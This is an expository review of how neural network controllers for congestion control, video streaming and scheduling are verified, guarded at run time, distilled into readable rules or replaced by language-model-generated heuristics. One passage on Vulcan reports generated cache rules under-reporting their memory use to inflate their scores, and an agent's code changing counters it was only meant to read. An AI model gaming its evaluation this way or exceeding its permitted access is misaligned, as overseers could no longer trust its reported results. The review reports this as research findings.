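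Network size also affected verification. One version of Pensieve had 103,174 weights and constants, and another had 27,142. The two earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the smaller one left about 45% fewer queries undecided for the property about rising throughput. This suggests that engineers can sometimes make a controller easier to verify by using a smaller network, with little loss in performance. However, this is a single comparison on one controller, and a harder task may require a larger network.

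Orca's score on its delay requirements fell as its reward rose, but the larger Pensieve network broke the throughput property less often as training went on. A few violations remained at the end, and some queries that verifiers had proved safe at one stage of training became unsafe later.

The choice of verifier made a large difference. Of the queries settled for the larger Pensieve network, about 60% were settled by only one of the two verifiers. The choice also mattered for CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. Zangooei and colleagues tested four versions of CMARS, with two or three layers of 32 neurons and either 15 or 30 possible allocations. On the two-layer version with 15 allocations, a mixed-integer solver settled all 56 robustness queries, proving 42 safe and finding violations in 14, while Marabou left 31 undecided. With a third layer, Marabou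 did better, finding 41 violations while the mixed-integer solver found 24.

Orca's low certified shares came from a single verification method, so other verifiers might have certified or refuted many of the undecided cases.

CMARS also shows why the number of safe queries can mislead. On the two-layer version with 30 allocations, the mixed-integer solver proved 208 of 210 robustness queries safe, but the other two were violations, so the property was false. All four versions broke all three of their properties. In one counterexample, the radio network had few active devices and little traffic, yet changes of no more than 0.001 to inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 made the controller allocate 29 units of radio capacity instead of 3. Ordinary testing could easily miss such a narrow failure.

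A version of Aurora with nine inputs satisfied all three of its properties over 70% of each input's range, but not over the full range. One property was robustness, and the other two required that Aurora not switch from speeding up to slowing down when more packets get through or when latency falls. A switch counted only if the network's output moved from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, so small changes around zero were allowed.

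These proofs cover only about 4% of all input combinations, because they cover 70% of the range of each of nine inputs, and 0.7⁹ is roughly 0.04. The excluded combinations may also include the most ordinary conditions. For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues trimmed each range equally at both ends. If they did the same for Aurora, the proofs exclude a link with no loss or an empty queue, because perfect delivery and minimum latency lie at the ends of their ranges.

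### What the proofs leave out

Researchers who favour verification acknowledge that a proof about a neural network is not yet a proof about the system it controls. Dethise and colleagues describe verifying a controller in a changing environment as a larger problem than verifying its neural network. whiRL includes a little of the environment through its transition relation, but for Aurora this mostly keeps the history of measurements consistent between steps and does not describe how a queue grows when the sender speeds up. Such a proof can establish that Aurora slows down under heavy loss, but not that it will use at least 80% of a link, because that depends on how the link responds.

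The step limit matters less for some requirements than for others. diffRL compares single decisions, so its proofs apply at every moment of a run, as long as inputs stay within the stated range. It is harder to verify that the controller eventually does something. Bounded model checking covers such requirements only up to k steps. Although k-induction can remove that limit, it may need a k too large to compute.

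Someone also has to choose the numbers in each requirement. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that theirs, such as the 1% margin for latency, were somewhat arbitrary. They suggest several uses for a counterexample, including adding it to the training data or writing a rule that overrides the network in that situation. An engineer could include such a rule in whiRL's transition relation, so that the proof covers both the network and the rule.

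## The case for guarding the network at run time

An engineer who can't prove that a controller always behaves well can instead look for conditions in which it behaves badly and use a runtime guard to override it there. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes ReGuard, a system that automatically searches for these conditions and then writes the guard's rules.

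### Why search instead of prove

Hè and colleagues consider formal proof impractical because these controllers work in a closed loop, where a controller's actions change the environment it responds to. A proof about throughput would have to cover how the operating system kernel spaces out packets, how queues fill and drain, and how links vary, over hundreds of round trips. In the earlier tests of Aurora under lasting heavy loss, whiRL finished its search for sequences of up to eight consecutive decisions. Sage, a congestion controller that Hè and colleagues tested, makes a decision about every 10 milliseconds, so eight decisions cover less than a tenth of a second, while one of its failures lasts more than nine seconds.

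The objection is weaker for requirements about a single decision, such as the robustness requirement for Orca, because a verifier can check them without a model of the queue.

Saxena and colleagues have another reason to prefer guards. Engineers would struggle to build a model of an operating system to verify against. Even then, the model would only approximate the real system, so they would have to monitor the running system even after a successful proof.

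### Measuring failure by regret

A search for the lowest reward would mostly turn up hopeless conditions, such as a link with almost no capacity, where every controller does badly. ReGuard looks for high regret, the gap between what the controller achieved and the best achievable under the same conditions:

R(e) = J(π*; e) − J(π; e)

Here e is a scenario (a sequence of network conditions), J(π; e) is the total reward that the controller π receives in that scenario, and π* is the best possible policy for it. Since π* is unknown, ReGuard uses the best of several alternatives instead. For Sage, these are the hand-written controllers CUBIC, BBR and NewReno.

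The reward for Sage in each interval is

0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay − 0.15 × loss

where rate is the share of the link's capacity that the sender uses, delay is the minimum round-trip time divided by the current one, and loss is lost traffic as a share of capacity. Suppose capacity drops briefly and then returns. Sage uses 30% of it on average, with an empty queue and no loss, and scores 0.60 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.43. BBR uses 90%, with round trips 1.25 times the minimum, and scores 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. The table compares this scenario with a near-outage, using invented scores:

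| Scenario | Sage | BBR | CUBIC | NewReno | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-outage | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Brief drop in capacity | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

A search for low reward would pick the near-outage, which no controller could do much about, whereas a search for regret picks the brief drop, where Sage achieved 42% less than BBR.

ReGuard's search program is itself a reinforcement learner. It sets the link's conditions one interval at a time, observes how Sage reacts, and receives the regret as its reward. An emulator runs Sage and the three alternatives on separate copies of the link, so one controller's packets can't fill another's queue and affect its score. The emulator applies every change to all four copies at the same moment.

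The comparison is less fair to Pensieve, the video controller. ReGuard tries every possible series of bitrates for the next few chunks and picks the best one for the capacity that the search has chosen. This calculation uses the chunks' actual download speeds, which Pensieve has to predict, so even an excellent controller would show some regret. The third controller, Park, assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds. ReGuard compares it with three simple rules, which are to choose the server that will finish the job first, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one.

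### From bad scenarios to rules

High regret shows that a run went badly, but not which decisions caused it. ReGuard compares the controller's decisions with those of the better alternative and labels each situation "leave the decision alone", "back off" or "push harder". It uses the first label when the regret is small or the right direction is unclear.

A second program then searches for simple conditions that predict these labels. It takes its thresholds from the controller's behaviour on normal traces, so a "low" delivery rate might be one in the lowest tenth of normal values. Under one rule, Sage should send faster when recent loss is in the lowest quarter of normal values and both the highest and the average recent delivery rates are in the lowest tenth.

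When this rule applies, ReGuard adds a fixed step to Sage's output, keeping the result within the output's usual range. For Pensieve and Park, the rules exclude certain bitrates or servers, and ReGuard picks the remaining option that the network ranks highest. ReGuard does not change the network itself. Checking the rules is also fast enough for Sage, which makes a decision every 10 milliseconds. The checks raised the share of each interval used for the decision from 41% to at most 50%.

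ReGuard then searches for failures again, this time in the guarded controller. It adds the new failures to the old ones and relearns all the rules from the combined set, which avoids accumulating patches that contradict each other.

### What the search found

Hè and colleagues report that the three controllers lost 43–64% of the achievable performance in the scenarios ReGuard found. Guards from the first round removed 79–85% of that loss on similar scenarios that had not been used to learn the rules.

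| Controller | Gap on normal traces | Gap in scenarios found | Gap removed by first guard | Gap found after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80% | 3.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (logarithmic score) | 1.09 | 4.84 | 85% | 1.24 |

The last column is the more demanding test, because each new search could look for ways around the existing rules. After one round, a new search still found scenarios in which Sage lost 15.3% on average.

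The guards reduced the small gaps on normal traces by 19% for Pensieve, 33% for Sage and 36% for Park, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios often made their normal performance worse. The guards' benefit varied more on scenarios from other search methods. Sage's guards removed at least 90% of its gap on traces from two of these methods, but on traces from a third, Indago, the guards for Pensieve and Park removed only 22% and 36% of their gaps.

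Park's failure is the clearest. In one run, a few large jobs arrived in short bursts among many small ones. Park sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers. A rule that picks the server that would finish each job first, without knowing which jobs will come next, sent 81% of the same jobs to fast servers. Across all the scenarios found for Park, at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions.

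Sage reacted too strongly to sudden drops in capacity and then recovered too slowly. Over one 50-second trace, its window averaged 139 packets, compared with 1,066 for BBR. When the link's capacity fell from 150 to 5 megabits per second, Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11, and the window took 9.15 seconds to return to half its earlier size. BBR's window took 50 milliseconds.

BBR's quick recovery was also risky, because it had more than 1,300 packets in flight a tenth of a second after the drop. If the link was still at 5 megabits per second, those packets needed about three seconds to get through. The reward favours taking this risk, because doubling the minimum round-trip time lowers it by 0.125, while losing half the throughput lowers it by 0.30. Someone running video calls might choose other weights, and ReGuard would then find different failures and write different rules.

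The Pensieve result is less informative about ordinary use. On the logarithmic scale, 4.84 corresponds to about 69,000 points, and each second of frozen video subtracts 4.3 points, so the gap is equivalent to about four and a half hours of frozen video. Hè and colleagues describe Pensieve choosing the highest bitrate on a link carrying 0.001 megabits per second. That choice was wrong, but a four-second chunk would take nearly five hours to arrive at that bitrate and 20 minutes at the lowest one, so a viewer would have given up either way.

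### Simple controllers that take over from complex ones

The idea of guarding a component that nobody can verify is older than learned controllers. Sha explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program, Bubble Sort, but can't verify a faster, more complicated one. They can run the fast program, check its output, and use Bubble Sort if the output is out of order or late. A small verified component prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items. Together, these safeguards ensure that the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

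A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because its correctness may depend on what happens next. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, accepts a command if it would leave the system in a state that a simple, verified controller can handle. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Similarly, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller should stay within the limits of a simpler one, which is based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years.

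The main advantage of a run-time guard, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that engineers only have to verify the guard and its fallback. The proof does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the controller changes. This would save a lot of work for a neural network that engineers retrain often.

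The guard must act while the fallback can still help. Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall at speed v from distance d, and can slow down by at most one unit of speed per second. It can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2d. At a distance of 8, the highest safe speed is 4. At a speed of 5, no controller can prevent the crash, even though the vehicle has not yet reached the wall. A proof that the guard works therefore needs a model of the system that shows when the fallback can no longer help.

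Congestion control has no such model. A sender does not know the link's capacity, which can fall at any moment, so it cannot calculate anything equivalent to a stopping distance. ReGuard's comparison controllers are also unverified and have their own weaknesses. Hobbs and colleagues use the guard to enforce safety limits and leave performance to the main controller. ReGuard guards performance itself, so it does not inherit Simplex's guarantee.

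*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces verification of the fallback with checks while the system runs. In its case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such checks are much easier for aircraft, which follow known laws of motion, than for a shared link, whose traffic is harder to predict.

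### Guardrails inside operating systems

Saxena and colleagues propose guardrails for learned policies in the operating system kernel. Each guardrail specifies a property and an action to take when the property fails: record the failure, switch to a known policy, retrain the model, or lower the priority of some tasks. The properties can concern the model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system.

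One example is a guardrail for LinnOS, which predicts whether a storage device will answer slowly so that the system can send the request to another copy of the data. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often LinnOS has wrongly sent a request to a slow device. If the rate exceeds 5%, it turns the model off. In the demonstration, average latency fell after the model was turned off. Developers can use this kind of guard without knowing why the model fails, but it reacts only after users have had slow responses.

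Linux already includes a fallback of this kind for schedulers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the sched_ext framework lets people load their own scheduling programs and restores the default scheduler if it detects an error or a task that is ready to run but stalls. *MorphSched* (2026), a system that generates schedulers for particular workloads, uses sched_ext so that it can load a candidate, observe it and roll it back. The fallback limits the damage a bad scheduler can do, but a scheduler that is only slow might never trigger it.

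*LDOS*, a SIGOPS article by a team designing an operating system around learned policies, warns that a wrong decision deep in an operating system can be hard to notice, whereas people can often recognise a chatbot's mistake. The team plans to use both verification during training and monitors at run time.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of warning sign matters. They let Pensieve hand over to a simple rule that sets the bitrate by how much video the player has stored. On 30 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data, Pensieve alone usually did worse than this rule, and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. They tried three signs of trouble:

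- unfamiliar recent throughput
- disagreement among five networks that predict future reward
- disagreement among five separately trained versions of Pensieve

All three guards improved the average result, but with the last guard the average was still worse than choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained versions can learn different good policies, so disagreement between versions is a weak sign of danger.

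The guards also made Pensieve perform worse when the test data resembled the training data, though all three guarded versions still did better than the simple rule. Making a guard more sensitive catches more bad decisions but also interrupts more good ones. ReGuard avoided this loss of performance in its tests, perhaps because it corrects individual decisions in situations where the controller is known to have failed, whereas Rotman and colleagues' guards hand over control whenever they detect unusual conditions.

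### What a search cannot rule out

A scenario with high regret proves that the controller can do at least that badly. It gives no upper limit. Hè and colleagues prove a relation between the regret they find and the true worst case:

regret found ≥ worst-case regret − ε − δ

The term ε is how far the search fell short of the best scenario it could have found, and δ is how far the chosen alternative fell short of the best policy in the comparison group. If the search finds a regret of 0.31, with ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.10, the true worst case is at most 0.46. But nobody can measure ε for a learned search program, which may have missed a region. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is conditional and does not show that the search reaches any particular accuracy. The 3.8% gap for Sage after three rounds is therefore the average of what the last search found, and worse cases may exist.

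The search can also miss failures that Sage, CUBIC, BBR and NewReno all share. The measured regret is then close to zero, even if a different policy would have done well. The search did not cover fairness between several senders, which Hè and colleagues defer to future work.

The ReGuard paper argues that the bound improves as engineers add alternatives or strengthen the search, and that all this work happens before deployment. ReGuard's search also exposed larger failures than random conditions did, with an average gap in Sage of 63.8% compared with 40.7%. Rules learned from the larger failures protected better.

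### When the guard does harm

A guard can be wrong too. Under the rule quoted earlier, Sage sends more aggressively when loss and delivery rates are both low. Hè and colleagues explain that the round-trip time is not badly inflated then, but the rule does not check it. A sender on a slow link with a long queue could meet every condition. Sending more aggressively would then lengthen the queue, which the requirement against growth under high delay is supposed to prevent. Other rules may stop this, and the results on normal traces suggest that it is not common there. Still, someone has to check the rules as a set, together with the network they modify.

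The defenders can fairly answer that this flaw is visible in one line of the rule, while a similar flaw in Sage's weights would not be. An engineer could add a limit on delay to the rule and retest it.

Switching between controllers causes its own problems. Hobbs and colleagues warn of chatter, in which a guard changes the control signal abruptly. Saxena and colleagues note that guardrails can conflict, so that preventing one violation triggers another and the system oscillates. *Beyond the Monolithic Scheduler* (2025) describes a system that switches between Linux schedulers and enforces a waiting period between changes for this reason. Rotman and colleagues' guards require several warnings in a row before they hand over control.

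A guard that keeps control for too long wastes the learned controller's advantages. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control forever after a switch. The paper's version can return control to the neural network and retrain it while the system runs. ReGuard instead decides anew at every step whether to correct Sage, so it could start and stop within a few hundredths of a second. Each correction is small, which limits the effect, and rapid changes should be less likely because many of Sage's inputs are averages over recent periods.

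No general formula determines when a guard should step in. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each system. The designers of Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16s out of dives when a crash is imminent, ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. During its development, a pilot explained that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

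## The case for replacing the network with readable code

ReGuard's rules are readable, but the network they correct still makes most of the decisions. Other researchers want the finished system to contain no network, only a program that people can read and ordinary tools can check. Engineers can get such a program through distillation, in which they train a network and then fit a simpler rule to its decisions, or they can have a language model write the rule directly.

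### Fitting a rule to a network's decisions

In distillation, engineers run a trained network in many situations, record its inputs and actions, and fit a simpler model to the records. This model is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Training a tree from the start by trial and error is harder. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024), which converts a neural cluster scheduler into a tree, notes that directly trained trees had trouble even balancing a pole on a cart.

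A decision tree with a single test can replace the toy controller described earlier. It grows the window if d₁ is below 0.375 and otherwise shrinks it. If every pair of delays is equally likely, the tree and the network make the same choice 89% of the time. But the network never grows the window when d₁ is at least 0.3 and d₂ is at least 0.7, whereas the tree grows it when d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.8. The tree therefore lacks a property that the network has, and the high average agreement hides this. However, an engineer can find the fault by reading the tree and fix it by adding one more test.

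Sharan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) distilled a version of Aurora in *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control*. Their search program assembled candidate rules from arithmetic, comparisons and functions such as the slope of recent latency. It compared each candidate's actions with Aurora's and kept modifying the best candidates. The resulting tree, SymbolicPCC, is small enough to explain test by test. It raises the sending rate while latency is steady, raises it by less once latency starts to climb, and lowers it when congestion sets in. A flag records whether the sender is still recovering from congestion.

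They also built a version with four trees. They trained four networks, each on a narrower range of link conditions, distilled each network into a tree, and added a selector that picks the tree whose conditions seem closest to the current ones.

| Controller | Operations per decision | Microseconds per decision | Throughput on a 30-megabit link with random loss | Error on a link of changing capacity |
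|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 1,488 | 864 | 27.6 | 53 |
| One tree | 48 | 23 | 28.4 | 85 |
| Four trees and a selector | 63 | 37 | 28.6 | 44 |
| BBR | not given | under 10 | 25.8 | 124 |
| CUBIC | not given | under 10 | 1.3 | 126 |

The last column is the mean squared gap between throughput and capacity on a link that switched between 20 and 40 megabits per second every five seconds. The single distilled tree did slightly better than Aurora on the steady link, but its error was 60% higher on the changing link, where quick reactions mattered most.

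The four trees more than made up for this loss, but their published training ranges cover only a quarter of the combinations of capacity and latency on which the original network was trained. For example, none of the four networks was trained on fast links with long delays, so on such a link the selector must choose a tree made for other conditions. The selector is also harder to read than the trees, because it works by comparing current measurements with stored examples.

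### Trees inside a network card

Nvidia distilled its learned controller, RL-CC, mainly for speed. RL-CC sets sending rates in data centres, where a round trip takes about 10 microseconds and the network card has about 2 microseconds for each decision. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original network had 2,753 weights and constants, too many for the card's memory. A smaller version that used only whole-number arithmetic took 450 microseconds per decision, and a simpler design took 17 microseconds.

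A single small tree performed poorly, so the team used boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones and adds up the outputs. With at most ten trees, each at most four tests deep, a decision took 0.9 microseconds.

In simulations that gave both policies the same decision time, the trees matched the simpler network almost exactly. With 2,048 flows, both delivered useful data at 90% of the link's rate, and their latencies differed by less than 1%. On real cards, the network was too slow to keep up with 64 flows, reaching 31% of the link's rate compared with 86% for the trees. With 16 flows, the network did better than the trees, reaching 91% compared with 86%.

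Nvidia then tested the trees on a live cluster of 64 machines. When 2,048 flows sent data to one machine, RL-CC lost an average of 0.8 packets per flow, while DCQCN, a popular hand-written algorithm, lost 28.5.

The trees are less readable than their size suggests. Each has up to 16 possible outputs, and the final decision is the sum of one output from each of ten trees, so a reader can't interpret any tree alone. To explain the policy, Fuhrer and colleagues gave it nine combinations of past and present conditions and recorded its responses. For instance, when an underused link reaches its target, RL-CC cuts its rate by 8%. They think RL-CC anticipates that other senders are speeding up too. This finding is useful, but the same method works on a neural network.

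A decision tree that nobody can read may still be easy for a tool to check. Each path through an ordinary tree covers a simple range of inputs and ends in a fixed action, so a tool can check the paths one at a time against the property being verified, without over-approximation. A computer can check a tree with 5,000 paths, far too many for a person to read, in a fraction of a second. Boosted trees are harder to check because the tool must consider which paths through the different trees can occur together.

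Later work has applied distillation to other controllers. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) trains a readable scheduler on the decisions of a reinforcement learner. In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a language model set the congestion window directly, and a second model, GPT-5, summarised the recorded decisions as rules, such as enlarging the window only after latency and throughput had been stable. The rules closely matched the recorded decisions but, as with any distilled rules, may not match the original controller's decisions in other runs.

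### Having a language model write the rule

Several systems use language models to search for better heuristics, the simple decision rules that software relies on. Engineers supply a template for the rule and a program that scores candidates. The language model writes candidates as code, the program scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples for the next round.

AlphaEvolve, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind, produced a rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let c be the processor capacity that a job needs, divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule is:

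score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score among those that can run the job. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 20 free processors and 16 free gigabytes scores −5.8, although it has more room, because placing the job there would leave 18 free processors with only 8 gigabytes of free memory.

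A few lines of algebra confirm that this holds in general. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c equals m, so of two machines with the same c + m, the better-balanced one always scores higher. An engineer can also see from the formula that the rule divides by zero if a job requests no memory, so other code must prevent that case. They could not learn either fact by reading Aurora's weights.

The formula does not show how much capacity the rule will save, so Google measured that by simulating past workloads, testing the rule on newer ones and then monitoring it in use. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The developers chose it over a deep reinforcement learning policy because it performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The rule only ranks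 machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine unable to run it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes further uses, including new rules for the Spanner database that cut the extra data it writes to storage by 20%. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey from November, compares how several such systems tested their results and finds that only AlphaEvolve reports production use.

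### Whether anyone understands the generated code

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) presents PolicySmith, which generates rules for caches and congestion control. A cache keeps copies of recently used data and needs a rule for what to discard when it is full. PolicySmith used a small language model to generate 500 candidate rules for one recorded workload. The best candidate outperformed all 14 existing algorithms it was compared with on 48% of the workloads in the same collection. Eight such searches cost about $7 in fees.

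The winning rule is about 20 lines long. An object's score starts at 20 times its number of accesses. It then loses a point for every 300 units of time since the last access and another for every 500 bytes of size. Further tests add or subtract fixed amounts. A reader can follow these steps but can't tell from the code why the numbers are 300 and 500.

One line may not do what its readers think. It takes 30 points off any object whose last access time is below the 75th percentile of "ages", and Dwivedula and colleagues describe this as a penalty for old objects. If ages are lengths of time, as the name suggests, the line compares a time of day with a duration and won't reliably pick out old objects. The rule scored well anyway, so the search kept it. A reader can spot this problem in the code, but it would be far harder to find in a network's weights.

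Part of the search resembles training a network. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches on mathematical and programming-contest problems. The most common edit was adjusting numerical constants, and about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. On the contest problems, two of the four search systems overfitted at least 30% of the time: their gains on the public tests did not carry over to hidden ones. Code produced this way may contain numbers and conditions that nobody chose for a reason.

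Supporters can reply that engineers don't have to accept the first rule that scores well, and can reward shorter programs, delete lines to see whether performance drops, or ask for a formula as simple as Borg's. But this work takes engineers' time, and part of the appeal of generated code is that they can produce a new rule for every workload. In a later paper, the PolicySmith group itself calls manual review impractical at that scale and relies on automatic guarantees instead.

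### Faults that a network does not have

That later paper, *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), shows why such guarantees are necessary. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote a cache simulator's eviction rule ten times. Four versions changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another could release the same memory twice, which can crash a program, and the tests did not trigger this bug. In a separate search, several rules, including the best-scoring one, under-reported their memory use. The simulator therefore let them store more objects than the cache could hold, which inflated their scores. A neural network that only outputs a number can't make any of these mistakes.

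Vulcan has the language model write only a function that ranks options or computes a value, in a small language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid program in this language is guaranteed to finish and to use memory safely, provided the trusted code it calls does too. *Utility Function is All You Need* (2026) similarly has the model write only the function that a congestion controller uses to judge network conditions.

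Code that passes a safety check can still perform badly. When PolicySmith generated 100 congestion controllers for the Linux kernel, 63 passed the kernel's safety checker on the first attempt, and 19 more passed after the language model received the error messages. On a 12-megabit test link, the accepted controllers used from 23% to 98% of the capacity.

Generated rules, like networks, can fail in unusual conditions. According to *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026), most systems that generate heuristics optimise average performance and largely neglect the worst cases. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) gives the language model examples of inputs on which its rule did badly and explains why. The resulting rules performed about 28 times better in the worst case than those from FunSearch, an earlier search system, and also performed better on average. *From Intents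 to Algorithms* (2026) also feeds failures back to the model, after rejecting any candidate that fails its structural and run-time checks.

This kind of feedback is easier to use with code than with a network, because the model can rewrite the condition responsible and leave the other lines alone. The new version may still not be better everywhere.

### What readable code costs in performance

The evidence is mixed on whether engineers must give up speed or quality to get rules they can inspect. Google's developers found that their formula beat the reinforcement learning alternative, and *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that AI-generated algorithms already outperform human designs on several systems problems.

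Vulcan produced a rule for a scheduler that rents spot machines, which are spare cloud computers that cost less but can become unavailable at any time. The rule treats these machines as scarce if they have recently been available less than 35% of the time, or less than half the time and only in short stretches. The scheduler then switches to reliable machines sooner. In simulation, the rule saved 4.9 times as much as the best hand-written rule and 1.7 times as much as a rule from an unrestricted search. When jobs could also move between regions, restricting the language model reduced the savings by about 7%.

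Vulcan's rules did less well for caches. They beat all nine rival algorithms in only 2 of 32 settings, though they ranked in the top three in 13. LRB, a machine-learned cache policy, did better than Vulcan in six settings but took 27 times as long to run. The simpler rule may still be the better choice for a component that makes decisions constantly.

These comparisons cover tasks whose inputs, such as access counts or free memory, already summarise the situation. They don't show that a short program could replace a network that has to find patterns in raw data.

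### Proofs written by AI

Code would have a further advantage if AI could also prove it correct. Verus verifies programs in Rust, a language popular for systems software. Engineers write a specification, which defines what a function must do, and add annotations that guide the proof. Complicated proofs also need lemmas, intermediate results that someone has to think of and prove first.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, took 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems, including an operating system and a storage system. They removed the human-written proofs and asked language models, working as coding agents, to supply new ones:

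| Model | Released | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |

Each task took Opus 4.5 about 15 minutes and cost about $14. Language models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished. However, the tasks included the statements of any lemmas the experts had used. Without those statements, Opus 4.5 proved 41% of the relevant tasks from the hardest project, at $96 each.

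*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on this harder problem in November. GPT-6 Sol proved 52 of 60 sampled targets without any of the original lemmas, on a budget of $5 per attempt. To measure how much help a model needs, the benchmark also removes the original proof material step by step and counts each step as a level. GPT-6 Sol could reliably solve only 35% of the levels, because it failed mostly on the targets with the longest proofs, which account for most of the levels.

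These results weaken one argument for networks, which is that verifying them requires no hand-written annotations, while verifying ordinary code often does. AI can now write many of these annotations in minutes. If this progress continues, engineers will be able to prove properties of larger programs without hiring specialists, although someone must still make sure the specification is right.

AI-written proofs help less with the decision rule itself. A rule as short as Borg's needs little help, and a Vulcan function also needs little because its language already guarantees memory safety. AI-written proofs are more useful for the code around the rule, such as the part of a cache that stores and retrieves objects. Engineers have to verify that code whether a formula or a neural network decides which objects to keep.

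## Does a proof depend on understanding the component?

Nothing in a neural network is hidden, although the common argument starts from opacity. An engineer can work out Aurora's response to any measurement with a calculator, given enough time. But its weights lack structure that a written proof can follow, such as named parts, contracts and invariants. The main question is whether a proof needs this structure, or whether the structure only makes some proofs shorter.

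### A proof by cases

Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose that y must never exceed 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. The simplest verifier computes an interval for each neuron and adds the intervals. As with the toy controller, this leaves the requirement undecided, because the sum combines two values that can't occur together. The verifier can then cut the range at x = 0 and treat each half separately:

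| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Both halves meet the requirement, so the verifier has proved it. A programmer would have written the same function with two branches:

```
if x >= 0:
    y = x
else:
    y = -x
```

Most readers will recognise this as the absolute value of x. They know at once that if the size of x is limited to 1, or to any other value, y can't exceed that value. The verifier proved the bound without using this fact, but it had to check an extra case, and its proof covers only one range of x.

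### How the cases multiply

Each ReLU works like an if-statement. Once we fix which branch every neuron takes, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to check. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches. Orca has 512 neurons in the two layers before its output. If each applies ReLU or another function made of two straight pieces, there are up to 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Checking a requirement about t decisions in a row takes t copies of the network, which raises the limit to 2^(tn).

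Many of these combinations may never occur. The border between a neuron's two cases is a flat surface in the space of inputs. In a first layer of 32 neurons with two inputs, the 32 borders divide the space into at most 529 regions, so at most 529 of the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations can occur. A controller with very few inputs is therefore easier to verify than its neuron count suggests. This doesn't help much with Aurora. Its first layer also has 32 neurons, but with 30 inputs, all but 33 of the 4.3 billion combinations could occur.

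Hand-written code can also have too many cases to check one by one, because a program with n if-statements in a row has up to 2ⁿ paths. But a large number of cases does not by itself make verification impractical. whiRL's search of eight consecutive decisions by the ReLU version of Aurora involved 384 neurons and up to 2³⁸⁴ cases. It finished within hours, so it can't have checked every case separately.

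### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is an NP-complete problem. A method that solved every such problem quickly would also solve a huge family of other problems quickly, including the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and nobody has found such a method. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show the connection by building logic out of neurons, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

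- not a: 1 − a
- a or b: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- a and b: ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a is exactly 0 or 1: a − ReLU(2a − 1) = 0

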